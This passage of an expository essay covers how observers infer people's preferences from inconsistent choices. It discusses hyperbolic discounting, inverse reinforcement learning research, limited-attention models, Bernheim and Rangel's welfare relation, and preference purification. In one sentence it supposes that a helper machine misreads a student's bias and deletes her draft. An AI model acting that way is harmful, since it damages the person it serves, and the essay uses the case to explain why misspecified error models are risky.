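Her two choices then look like this:

| | Chocolate | Apple |
|---|---|---|
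| Choosing on the day | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |
| Ordering seven days ahead | 6/8 = 0.75 | 10/9 = 1.11 |

She takes the chocolate when choosing on the day but orders the apple when choosing a week ahead, although their values before discounting stay at 6 and 10. An extra day's wait halves the apple's value when she could have the chocolate immediately, but makes little difference when she has to wait a week for either.

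Not all impatience has this effect. Suppose each day of waiting halved the value of a reward. On the day, the chocolate would still be worth 6 and the apple 5. A week earlier, both values would be divided by 128, so the chocolate would still be worth more. Economists call this exponential discounting, and under it, delaying two rewards by the same amount never reverses the choice between them.

The observer can infer only a range of relative values from two choices. The choice on the day shows that the apple is worth less than twice as much as the chocolate, and the choice a week ahead shows that it is worth more than 1.125 times as much. So on this model, Mira wants the apple more.

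"Wants more" here means that she would choose it if waiting didn't matter to her. The formula does not show that her impatience is a mistake. An economist could accept every number in the table and still say that Mira cares more about the present than the future, and that each choice is right for her when she makes it. The observer needs a normative assumption to treat the undiscounted amounts as her real wants.

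### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. They were concerned with people like the woman who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that ignores her wish may predict her behaviour very well and still get her values wrong.

In their examples, an agent walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. It can go to a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut store. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a moment later, so donuts can be more tempting from close by. The agent multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience, and its choices are slightly random.

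Evans and colleagues call an impatient agent naive if it doesn't foresee its own impatience and sophisticated if it does. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store, and goes into the store when she gets close to it. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to the cafe.

The algorithm starts with a large set of possible agents. Each has its own utilities, beliefs about which places are open, level of randomness and value of k, and is naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all. For each one, the algorithm calculates how likely that agent would be to walk the observed route, and then applies Bayes' rule:

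P(agent | route) ∝ P(route | agent) × P(agent).

Alice's route makes little sense for someone who only wanted donuts, because the other branch was nearer to where she started. The algorithm infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe, since she set off for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. Beth's route is more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed. She may have been avoiding temptation, or heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The algorithm assigns a probability to each explanation.

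In another example, the agent goes to the donut store twice and the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, because the agent took a long detour around the donut store on the walk that ended at the cafe. Someone who only counted visits would conclude that the agent prefers donuts.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the agent liked the cafe, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations in which it gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, people wrote their own explanations without this evidence. The three most common kinds were also the three that the algorithm favoured, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. When 50 people judged the three walks together, 54% said that the agent preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error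 was 7 percentage points, so this is compatible with an even split, but counting visits would have suggested that it preferred the donuts.

The agreement suggests that the algorithm makes roughly the same assumptions as people. It doesn't show that those assumptions are true, since the agent on the grid was a drawing with no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for further work.

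### Learning the error from data

Evans and colleagues chose the possible errors themselves, and a bad choice could do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She probably underestimated the work, but an observer who explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. A machine designed to help her might act on that conclusion by deleting her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

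Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents that moved around grids containing good and bad locations. Some agents were impatient, some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed, and some could plan only a few steps ahead. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a set of rewards as input and producing a policy.

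To make any progress, they had to assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This was not enough, because an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants could also do so consistently. They added a further assumption in one of two ways:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns how the agent plans from tasks in which the researchers already know what it wants. They then keep the planner fixed and look for the rewards that best explain the other tasks.
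- **The agent is nearly rational.** The researchers push the network towards good planning while they fit the planner and the rewards together.

Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network could only approximate an exact planner's calculations, and the approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, researchers should combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

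Better networks could reduce this loss, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions. An observer might assume that Mira wants to pay as little as possible when two shops sell identical apples. He could then learn how she plans from her mistakes about prices, and use that model of her planning to interpret her choices between apples and chocolate. But people may deal with prices and temptation quite differently. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

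### What a known error can reveal

Errors can make a person's wants harder to infer, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that they can also make those wants easier to infer, provided the observer knows what the errors are.

Mira shows how this can happen. A perfectly patient person who always takes the apple reveals that she prefers it, but not by how much. Mira's impatience pulls her towards the chocolate, so the point at which she gives in tells us how strong her preference for the apple is. If she switches when the snack is d days away, the present values must be equal at that point, which means that

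apple / chocolate = (2 + d) / (1 + d).

With our numbers, she switches half a day before eating. An observer who knew this and how she discounts could calculate that the apple is worth 2.5/1.5, or 5/3, times as much as the chocolate.

Chan and colleagues measured how much an agent's behaviour reduces an observer's uncertainty about the agent's rewards. They proved that in some cases a perfectly rational agent behaves the same way whatever its rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them, while an irrational agent reveals them completely. Random errors can make behaviour more informative. If two people both prefer apples and never err, they will both always take the apple, even if one has a much stronger preference. If the chance of an error depends on the strength of the preference, the observer can tell them apart by how often each takes something else.

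They also simulated eight forms of irrationality in small, randomly generated environments. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality made an agent's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned furthest ahead merged between two other cars regardless of their rewards. Short-sighted drivers did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. Watching the most short-sighted driver gave an observer about half of the information needed to tell four possible sets of rewards apart, while watching the driver who planned furthest ahead gave less than 1%.

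An observer who doesn't know about the errors may do very badly. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as if they were merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than if they had ignored the agents' behaviour and kept their initial guess. For example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it cannot see a large one further away. An observer who thinks the agent has seen both will conclude that the agent doesn't value the large reward much more than the small one.

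Getting the type of error right but its strength wrong often did much less harm. Suppose the observer knows that Mira discounts hyperbolically and switches half a day before eating, but not that k is 1. If he guesses 0.5, he will infer that the apple is worth 1.4 times as much as the chocolate, and if he guesses 2, twice as much. Either way, he gets the ratio wrong but correctly infers that she values the apple more.

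Chan and colleagues had good reason to rely on simulated agents, because experimenters can check an inference about a real person's rewards only if they already know those rewards. Learning them from the person's behaviour or own reports would require assumptions about their errors.

### When the error model is wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model leads to only a small mistake about what she wants. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asks how closely models need to match people. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even a very mild departure from the assumed model can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards.

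A model that is wrong about only one choice in a hundred can underestimate the strength of a preference by more than half. Suppose a man prefers apples to stale buns so strongly that, by the exp(βU) rule, he would take the bun only about once in 22,000 choices, so β times the difference in utility is 10. But he also presses the wrong button once in every 100 choices. An observer who applies the rule sees odds of 99 to 1 and infers a value of about 4.6 instead of 10.

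Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also began with a negative result. If actions can vary continuously, then for any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. They proved this by constructing a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They thought real people were unlikely to behave this way.

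They then proved that under a further condition,

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence is a standard measure of how badly the model's probabilities describe what the person does, and the positive number c is larger when changes in rewards show up more clearly in behaviour. The bound shrinks as the model improves. Hong and colleagues explain the condition as meaning, roughly, that if making chocolate more rewarding has led someone to choose it over vanilla, making it even more rewarding will never lead her back to vanilla. In their experiments with several simulated biases and one they derived from real people's behaviour, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

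But the formal condition, called strong log-concavity, is stricter than this explanation suggests. The condition fails for the man who sometimes presses the wrong button. As his preference for apples grows, his chance of taking the bun falls steeply and then levels off at 1%, and the condition rules out this levelling off. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this common kind of mistake.

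An observer also cannot easily know that the divergence is small. The theorem compares what a person does with what the model predicts for someone who has her actual wants. Suppose an observer watches Mira only on the day and models her as slightly random. He can fit everything he sees by assuming that she strongly prefers chocolate. But if the apple is worth 10 to her and the chocolate 6, his model predicts that a person with these wants will usually take the apple. The divergence is then large, even though the model seems to fit perfectly. Better models help under Hong and colleagues' condition, but an observer cannot tell how good his model is only by checking how well it fits.

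### Limited attention

Economists have developed their own models of error. In one of the best known, by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), a person has a fixed ranking of the options but may not notice all of them. She chooses the highest-ranked option she notices.

Without some restriction on what she notices, the model could explain any choice, since she might notice only the option she takes. It therefore assumes that removing an option she doesn't notice won't change what else she notices. An observer can then infer part of her ranking. Suppose she takes an apple from a tray of snacks, but takes something else when the chocolate is removed. She must have noticed the chocolate when it was there, and since she took the apple anyway, she prefers the apple to the chocolate.

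Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, showed how much such models can leave open. One of their examples has the same structure as these choices by a canteen customer:

| On offer | He takes |
|---|---|
| Apple and chocolate | Apple |
| Chocolate and bun | Chocolate |
| Apple and bun | Bun |
| All three | Apple |

His choices between pairs form a cycle, so no single ranking explains them if he notices every option. Under the limited-attention model, he must prefer the apple to the chocolate, because removing the chocolate from the full tray changes his choice from the apple to the bun. But Akgün and Gerasimou found 11 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention that fit all four choices. The bun comes first in some of them, second in others, and last in others.

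A slightly different model assumes that people overlook things when there are too many of them, so if they notice an item in a large set, they also notice it in a smaller one. The customer took the apple from the full tray, so he must have noticed it when the only alternative was the bun. He took the bun that time, so he prefers it to the apple. Six combinations fit his choices under this model, and the apple is his favourite in none of them, whereas it is his favourite in nine of the 11 that fit under the other model.

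He might also be shortlisting, which means using one criterion to eliminate some options and another to choose from the rest. For instance, he may rule out the bun whenever chocolate is available, then choose by the ranking bun, apple, chocolate. Akgün and Gerasimou found 12 versions of this model that fit his choices. An observer can't narrow these down by watching him choose from other sets, because there are no others with only three snacks.

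Akgün and Gerasimou then looked at choices by real people, members of an online knitting community who had chosen from every set of two or more out of four dresses. Of the 277 participants with complete answers, 195 were perfectly consistent. The limited-attention model fitted 75 of the other 82, but an average of 1,932 versions of it fitted each of those 75 people. Akgün and Gerasimou discarded any version if another had the same ranking and let the person notice more, which left about eight versions per person. They chose this rule because it brings people closer to full rationality. This is a reasonable kind of charity, but the choices themselves could not support it.

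The model also fitted 37% of simulated participants who chose at random. In a second experiment, with five ponchos and some sets missing, it fitted every participant and every random chooser, so its perfect fit there is no evidence that people had limited attention.

When Akgün and Gerasimou instead treated the inconsistent participants as ordinary choosers who had made one or two mistakes, usually only one ranking came closest to their choices. They describe this as a trade-off between fitting the data perfectly and getting a definite answer. But a definite answer may still be wrong. Mira's ten choices also had a single closest ranking, which depended on when the observer had watched her.

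### Attention and prices

Two error models can imply different policies even if they predict the same sales. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, Patel (2025) studies shoppers who have the same preferences but ignore anything priced above a cutoff that varies by shopper. He compares them with fully attentive shoppers who have different preferences. Under the common assumption that income doesn't affect what a product is worth to people, any sales data that fit the attentive shoppers also fit the inattentive ones.

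Suppose a canteen has 100 customers and sells 60 hot lunches a day at $10. When it raises the price to $12, sales fall to 40, and nobody would buy a lunch at $20. If the customers are attentive, the 20 who stopped buying must value a lunch at between $10 and $12, so each of them loses at most $2. If the customers instead have the same preferences and differ only in attention, a lunch is worth $20 to everyone. The 20 who stopped buying then lose $10 each, because they no longer get a $20 lunch for $10. The 40 who still buy lose $2 each in both cases. The total loss is at most $120 if the customers are attentive and $280 if they differ only in attention.

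Patel proves that the losses are generally larger under the attention model. An economist who assumes full attention may therefore underestimate the harm from a price rise, and won't be able to detect the mistake from sales figures. Asking customers what they considered could help. Patel mentions a survey experiment by Yee and colleagues (2007) in which, for about half of the respondents, a high price affected which smartphones they considered.

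### Evidence from the brain

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, examines what brain measurements could add to choices as evidence of preferences. In simple learning experiments, the activity of dopamine neurons resembles a prediction error, the difference between how good an outcome is and how good the animal expected it to be. An unexpected reward produces a burst of activity. Once the animal has learned that a signal comes before the reward, the burst follows the signal instead, and activity drops if the reward does not arrive.

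A model of what someone expects at each moment therefore also predicts signals in her brain. Zhu proves that, given certain assumptions about the measurements, brain data can distinguish between two models that fit the same choices if and only if the models predict different signals for those choices.

Zhu's main example is smoking. According to Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, smokers consistently weigh present pleasures against future harms and make no mistake. According to a rival theory, cues associated with smoking temporarily make people care less about their long-term interests. Zhu argues that both theories can predict the same rates of taking up smoking, the same response to an expected price rise and the same stated wish to stop. But they imply different prediction errors in the brain, so researchers could in principle use scans to tell them apart.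 Zhu doesn't think current evidence is enough to do this, because it comes mainly from animals and from people looking at smoking-related cues, while the theories concern decisions to buy cigarettes.

Such a test also depends on assumptions about what the signals mean. If we know only that a stronger signal means a larger prediction error, we can't distinguish two theories that rank the errors in the same order and differ only in how much larger some errors are than others. To distinguish them, we have to assume that equal increases in the signal stand for equal increases in the error.

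No scan can choose the standard by which to judge someone's welfare. Zhu considers a model in which a person acts on

λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that may fall when temptation is near. Scans might help an observer estimate how far it falls when Mira sees the chocolate. But the model predicts the same choices and the same brain activity whether only her long-run utility counts towards her welfare or her short-run utility counts too, so neither kind of data can settle that question.

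### Choosing between error models

An observer considering several error models can often find evidence to decide between them. With our numbers, hyperbolic discounting predicts that Mira will order the apple if she orders more than half a day before eating and the chocolate if she orders later. If she still orders the apple an hour before eating, we need to change the numbers. If she orders the apple three days ahead but the chocolate both earlier and later than that, the model can't fit her choices with any numbers.

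But a different model can pass the same tests and reverse the conclusion. Suppose Mira is perfectly patient and would get 12 from the chocolate and 10 from the apple. Her only error is that she can't fully imagine the taste of chocolate in advance. When she is d days away from eating it, she takes into account only this share of its value:

share = (2 + d) / (2 + 2d).

On the day, the share is 1, so the chocolate seems worth 12 to her and she takes it. Half a day ahead, the share is 5/6, and the two snacks seem equally good. A week ahead, it is 9/16, so the chocolate seems worth only 6.75 and she orders the apple. She makes the same choice as a hyperbolic discounter at every distance, but in this model she really wants the chocolate, and her mistake is ordering the apple.

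The observer could try to decide between these models by offering Mira choices about money. Evans and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both note that people may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but still take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this reversal, since 110/32 is more than 100/31 but 110/2 is less than 100. Being unable to imagine the taste of chocolate does not explain it. If Mira also reverses her choices about money, that seems to favour the view that she is impatient and wants the apple.

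Her choices about money help show which snack she wants only if she makes the same kind of error about both. She could instead be impatient about money and bad at imagining chocolate. An observer who takes that possibility seriously can't infer anything about the snacks from her choices about money. One who thinks it unlikely will be more confident that she wants the apple, but his confidence comes partly from his view of which errors people are likely to combine.

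Evans and colleagues' algorithm has the same limitation. Its list of possible agents includes some that are impatient and some with false beliefs about which places are open, but none that misjudge how good the donuts will taste. The algorithm gives such an agent a probability of zero before analysing any walks, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however many it analyses.

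## Relying only on choices that never conflict

Mira switches between the apple and the chocolate, but she never takes the stale bun when she could have either. Even without a theory of temptation, it seems safe to conclude that replacing her bun with an apple would make her better off. Bernheim and Rangel base their method of judging people's welfare on choices like these. They rank one option above another only if a person's choices never conflict about the two, and they leave all other pairs unranked.

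They don't claim that this ranking reveals what people really want. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives two reasons to stop looking for that: many accounts of a person's objectives fit the same choices, and the person may not have any objectives to find. Someone might choose her lunch from a checklist, first ruling out anything with meat, then anything over $10, and so on. Her choices would satisfy the weak axiom, so a utility function would fit them, even if she had no underlying goal.

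Bernheim mentions three reasons to defer to choices anyway. Choices may be good evidence of what makes people well off, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or they may deserve respect for their own sake. The first reason is itself an assumption about how choices relate to well-being, but the other two don't depend on the chooser's mental state.

### The unambiguous choice relation

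A choice situation is a pair (X, d), where X is a set of options and d is a frame. When Mira orders from the full menu a week ahead, her situation is ({apple, chocolate, bun}, ahead). The unambiguous choice relation, written P*, is defined as follows:

x P* y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is available.

If someone's choices satisfy the weak axiom and don't depend on the frame, P* is her ordinary revealed preference. For everyone else, P* ranks fewer pairs.

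Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never contains a cycle, however erratic the person is. They assume that she always chooses something, and that every finite set of options appears in at least one of the situations. Now suppose there were a cycle:

x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, …, xₙ P* x₁.

If she is offered only these n options, each one has another in the set that ranks above it. By the definition of P*, she never takes an option when one that ranks above it is available. So she can't take any of them, which contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something.

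The stamp collector's preferences between pairs form a cycle, but if someone offers her all three stamps, she has to pick one. If she picks A, she has chosen it when C was available, so C no longer ranks above A, which breaks the cycle.

Because P* has no cycles, every finite menu has at least one option that no other option on it outranks. The person always chooses such an option, so P* never contradicts a choice. Any richer ranking contradicts at least one choice, because if it places x above y and P* doesn't, she must have chosen y at least once when x was available.

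However, P* may fail to be transitive. Recall the canteen customer whose choices between pairs formed a cycle, and who took the apple from the full tray. Bernheim and Rangel use an example with the same structure. He never took the chocolate when the apple was available, or the bun when the chocolate was available, so

apple P* chocolate and chocolate P* bun.

But he once took the bun when he could have had the apple, so the apple doesn't rank above the bun. If a planner replaces his bun with chocolate, and later the chocolate with an apple, each change is an unambiguous improvement, but the overall change from bun to apple is not. The planner can be sure only that the bun doesn't rank above the apple.

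### Mira's partial ranking

Mira's choices between pairs give the following results:

| Pair | Week ahead | On the day | P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, bun | Apple | Apple | Apple above bun |
| Chocolate, bun | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate above bun |
| Apple, chocolate | Apple | Chocolate | Unranked |

Her choices from the full menu change nothing, since she takes the apple ahead and the chocolate on the day.

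This is a partial ranking, and no utility function over the three snacks can represent it. A utility function would have to give the apple and the chocolate either different numbers, which would rank them, or equal numbers, which would mean that Mira is indifferent. Being unranked is different from indifference, because if she were indifferent, taping a coin to the apple should make her choose it over the chocolate. If she still takes the chocolate on the day, the apple with the coin is also unranked against the chocolate, even though it ranks above the plain apple.

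Two utility functions together can represent P*, one for her choices a week ahead and one for her choices on the day. One snack then ranks above another if both functions give it the higher number. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this works whenever a person maximises some utility function within each frame and every menu can appear in every frame. A planner who follows P* treats her as if she were a different person in each frame, and makes only the changes that all of these people would welcome.

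The same method turns some prices into ranges. A student might value a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, and at $7.12 when selling it. If the difference is only a matter of framing, any sum above $7.12 ranks above the mug, any sum below $3.12 ranks below it, and sums in between are unranked. If someone broke her mug, an economist could say that $8 would be enough to compensate her and $3 would not, but couldn't say whether $5 would be.

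### How little it may rank

Suppose the canteen manager wants to know whether Mira would be better off if he took orders in advance or on the day. He can't tell from P*, because she would get the apple in one case and the chocolate in the other. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the effect of changing only the frame is always ambiguous. This limitation is serious because policymakers often have to choose frames, such as which pension plan to make the default.

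P* can also become less useful as the observer learns more. If Mira once grabs the bun by accident, the bun is no longer ranked below the other snacks, and P* ranks nothing. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) make this criticism in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. Bernheim and Rangel do prove that if everything a person chooses is close to the best option according to some utility function, P* is close to that function's ranking. This covers small errors, even frequent ones, but not a rare large one like taking the bun.

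Even mild impatience can leave P* ranking few options. Suppose a woman values any future reward at 95% of what it would be worth to her immediately, however long the wait. In a single choice between 10 today and 46 in thirty days, she takes the 46, which is worth 43.7 to her now. But suppose she has to decide day by day, and the reward on offer grows slightly each day. On the last day before the 46 arrives, she would take 44 immediately. The day before that, she expects to end up with 44, so she would take 42. If she foresees all of this, the same reasoning leads back to the first day, when she takes the 10. Since she has chosen 10 today when 46 was available, P* does not rank the 46 above it. By Bernheim and Rangel's formula, P* would rank the later reward higher only if it were more than about 46.6. They concede that with daily decisions and this much impatience, P* may be informative only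 about short-term problems.

They reply that we should follow choices where they give clear guidance and accept the ambiguity that remains. An LSE blog post adds, in defence of this approach, that desires for health or tastiness are vague, and there may be several permissible ways of trading one off against the other. Someone who does so differently on different occasions need not have made a mistake. If this is true of Mira, a complete ranking of her snacks would be more precise than the facts allow. This seems a good answer for the apple and the chocolate, but it doesn't help with the bun she grabbed by accident.

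### When choices agree and are still wrong

More worryingly, P* may rank options the wrong way round. Suppose the canteen customer likes the bun best, then the apple, then the chocolate, but doesn't notice the bun when there is chocolate on the tray. This fits all four of his choices. He takes the chocolate over the bun because he sees only the chocolate, and he takes the apple from the full tray because he sees only the apple and the chocolate. P* therefore ranks the chocolate, his least favourite snack, above the bun, his favourite.

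False beliefs can have the same effect. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, describes Norah, who always chooses to smoke because she wrongly believes her health won't change. The same error affects all her choices, so they never conflict, and P* ranks smoking above not smoking even if she later says she would like to quit.

### Pruning

To deal with such cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard, or "prune", some choices before constructing P*. A choice can be pruned if the person misunderstood her options, for instance because she overlooked or forgot something. Suppose someone chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we will trust the first choice. We would also discard the choices of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Bernheim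 and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect.

Pruning can help with the overlooked bun if the customer notices everything in some situations. For example, if he always takes the bun when someone reads out what is on the tray, an economist can discard his other choices and rank the bun first.

Pruning choices can remove conflicts but never add them, so P* never ranks fewer pairs afterwards. But pruning can create cycles. If an economist discards the customer's choice from the full tray because three options are too many for him to consider, P* ranks the apple above the chocolate, the chocolate above the bun, and the bun above the apple. The proof that P* has no cycles relies on a choice from the full set, which the economist has discarded.

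Pruning also requires us to judge which choices are mistakes, something Bernheim and Rangel had hoped to avoid. That judgement is easy to defend in the dark room, where we can check what the person could see, but much harder to defend in Mira's case, since she knows what both snacks are. Bernheim and Rangel argue that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards, so economists should discard the choices an addict makes when those cues are present. Someone might discard Mira's choices on the day for a similar reason, but anyone who thinks she can't properly imagine chocolate in advance would discard her orders instead.

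Ferreira discusses an almost identical case, in which Norah picks an apple a week ahead and a Snickers bar on the day. If we keep only choices made after careful deliberation, and assume that Norah deliberates more carefully in advance, the apple ranks first. Ferreira prefers to keep the choices that Norah would want to repeat when someone evaluates her welfare. If Norah stands by the Snickers at that point, it ranks first. Either rule gives a complete ranking of the two snacks by discarding one of the conflicting choices.

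Bernheim and Rangel point out that if we let Mira decide which of her choices should count, she would have to decide at some particular time. If she decides in advance, she is again judging the chocolate from a distance, which was the problem with her original order. Ferreira's proposal at least specifies when to ask her, though he accepts that her answer may change.

### Starting from a model of the distortion

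Rubinstein and Salant instead assume that a person has a true ranking and that frames distort it in a specified way. For each possible true ranking, their model lists the rankings she might display in her behaviour. An observer keeps every true ranking that could have produced all the displayed ones. If no true ranking could have done so, he rejects the model.

One of their examples fits Mira if we swap the days. Suppose the canteen menu is in alphabetical order: apple, bun, chocolate. She reads down it and takes the first snack that is good enough, or the best one available if none is, but her standards vary. A week ahead, she is less demanding and stops at the apple. On the day, she passes over the apple and takes the chocolate, so the apple isn't good enough and the chocolate must be better. When there is no chocolate that day, she takes the apple over the bun. Since the apple isn't good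 enough, she must have compared the two and found the apple better. The only true ranking that fits is chocolate, apple, bun.

In another of their models, people give a bonus to any option that the seller highlights. Suppose the chocolate is next to the till on the day, while the advance order form highlights nothing. Her advance orders then show her true ranking, which is apple, chocolate, bun.

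Either model gives a complete ranking, and so a utility function, but the two models rank different snacks first. The observer can test them. If he lists the chocolate first on the order form, the first model predicts that she will start ordering it. If he moves the chocolate away from the till, the second predicts that she will take the apple. Each new ranking she displays can only rule out candidates, so more data sharpen these inferences but can only make P* less informative. However, the observer must be willing to assume a model, and models that pass every test may still give different rankings.

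Rubinstein and Salant's approach can even reverse an unambiguous ranking. Suppose a woman ranks four options twice, from best to worst:

- First answer: c, b, a, d
- Second answer: d, b, a, c

She puts b above a both times. But suppose that whenever she ranks two options in the wrong order, she also reverses everything that truly lies between them. Rubinstein and Salant show that only two true rankings could then have produced both answers: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. In both, a is better than b. If the first ranking is correct, her first answer swaps only a and b, and her second reverses the whole list. If the second ranking is correct, her first answer reverses the whole list, and her second swaps only a and b.

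This model of error is rather contrived and may describe nobody. Bernheim and Rangel could also reply that they never claimed to find a hidden true ranking. But if the model were right about this woman, an adviser who replaced her a with b because of P* would make her worse off by her own true ranking. So although economists can construct P* without a model of error, anyone who uses it to help people has to assume that such errors are uncommon.

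### Where values enter

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that anyone who infers welfare from conflicting choices relies on values and should say which ones. They discuss three:

- **Normative individualism.** One option can be better for a person than another only if she chooses it over the other in some context, and it must be better if she does so in every context.
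- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for her doesn't depend on the context in which she chooses.
- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each context, whatever she chooses is better for her.

If someone's choices never vary with the context, the first value implies the other two, so economists who assume consistency don't have to choose between them. They do have to choose in Mira's case, because her choices vary. Normative individualism ranks the bun last but doesn't settle whether the apple or the chocolate is better. According to consumer sovereignty, the apple is better for her when she orders ahead and the chocolate is better on the day. According to normative context-independence, the same snack must be better both times, so if one is better, she chooses wrongly in one setting. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this conflict by leaving the two snacks unranked. But they still rely on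 values when they defer to choices that agree, and when they use the delegation test to classify the timing as a frame.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism and weaken consumer sovereignty. They propose that we defer to a choice only if the person knows about any irrelevant influences on it and accepts them. A shopper who buys more because of a scent she hasn't noticed would fail the first condition. Mira would probably meet it, since she knows that chocolate is harder to resist when it is in front of her. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add the second condition because an addict may know exactly what drives her choices and still wish that it didn't. We can't tell from Mira's choices between snacks whether she meets this condition.

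## Whether a true preference lies behind inconsistent choices

Suppose Mira's friend Ana thinks she truly prefers the apple, and her friend Ben thinks she truly prefers the chocolate. If they disagreed about which of two energy tariffs was cheaper for her, they could add up the bills. It is less clear what would settle this disagreement, since her choices support each of them at different times. Ana can say that Mira makes a mistake when she chooses the chocolate on the day, and Ben can say that her mistake is ordering the apple. But a choice can only be a mistake if there is something Mira really wants and sometimes fails to choose, and we have not yet asked whether there is.

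### Purifying preferences

Many behavioural economists assume that there is. They try to work out what a person would have preferred if her reasoning had not gone wrong. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, after a phrase of Hausman's. It rests on an argument like this:

1. People have underlying preferences that are coherent and do not depend on the frame.
2. When someone's choices do depend on the frame, errors of reasoning or lapses of self-control have kept her from acting on those preferences.
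3. So if we work out what she would choose without the errors and lapses, we will find her underlying preferences.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised a version of this idea in *Nudge* (2008). They imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever she displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make the customers better off, "as judged by themselves". She can't infer that judgement from their choices, because the choices change with the display. Thaler and Sunstein therefore appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

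This is supposed to distinguish the director from an ordinary paternalist. Infante and colleagues contrast her with a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child wants the chocolate and will enjoy it, so she isn't making a mistake. The parent overrules her for the sake of her health. If the director hides Mira's chocolate at the back of the counter, she claims to be helping Mira get what Mira herself wants. That is true only if Mira has an underlying preference for the apple that, unlike her choices, stays the same however the director arranges the food.

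Hausman defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", which means that a person ranks one option above another in the light of everything she thinks relevant. Such a ranking is more like a judgement than a feeling, so it can be mistaken. He thinks economists should try to correct preferences distorted by inattention, short-sightedness or addiction before using them to evaluate policies. He treats these purified preferences as evidence of what is good for people, but he doesn't believe that being well off consists in satisfying preferences, even purified ones.

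### Correcting a patient's answers

Some economists purify preferences by calculation. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about gambles with her health, but her answers conflict with expected utility theory. The doctor assumes that the patient's utilities are sound but that she distorted the probabilities, and corrects for the distortion.

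Infante and colleagues apply this method to the Allais gambles. It uses cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice by Tversky and Kahneman in which people treat a probability p as if it were a different number, w(p). Let a be the utility someone gains by going from nothing to $500,000, and let b be the utility she gains by going from there to $2,500,000. She will choose Gambles 1 and 4 if

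[w(1) − w(0.99)] × a > w(0.10) × b > [w(0.11) − w(0.10)] × a.

This is possible because she may give more weight to the step from 99% to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%. To purify her preferences, the doctor keeps a and b but replaces every weight with the real probability. Both differences in brackets are then 0.01, so the two inequalities contradict each other. The purified choices are Gambles 1 and 3 if a is more than ten times b, and Gambles 2 and 4 if it is less.

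The calculation gives a definite answer, but Infante and colleagues ask where the error was. If an experimenter tells someone that she has a 1% chance of winning nothing and then asks her what the chance is, she will say 1%. She chooses *as if* she had the probabilities wrong, but she knows what they are. Nor did she miscalculate expected utilities, because she wasn't trying to calculate them. Expected utility theory roughly describes what people choose, not how they think when choosing.

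The doctor still has to pick a treatment, and Infante and colleagues don't object if she makes the patient's answers consistent so that she can use her favourite model. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment might assign a single home to a man with two addresses, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where the man really lives.

### A rational agent inside a shell

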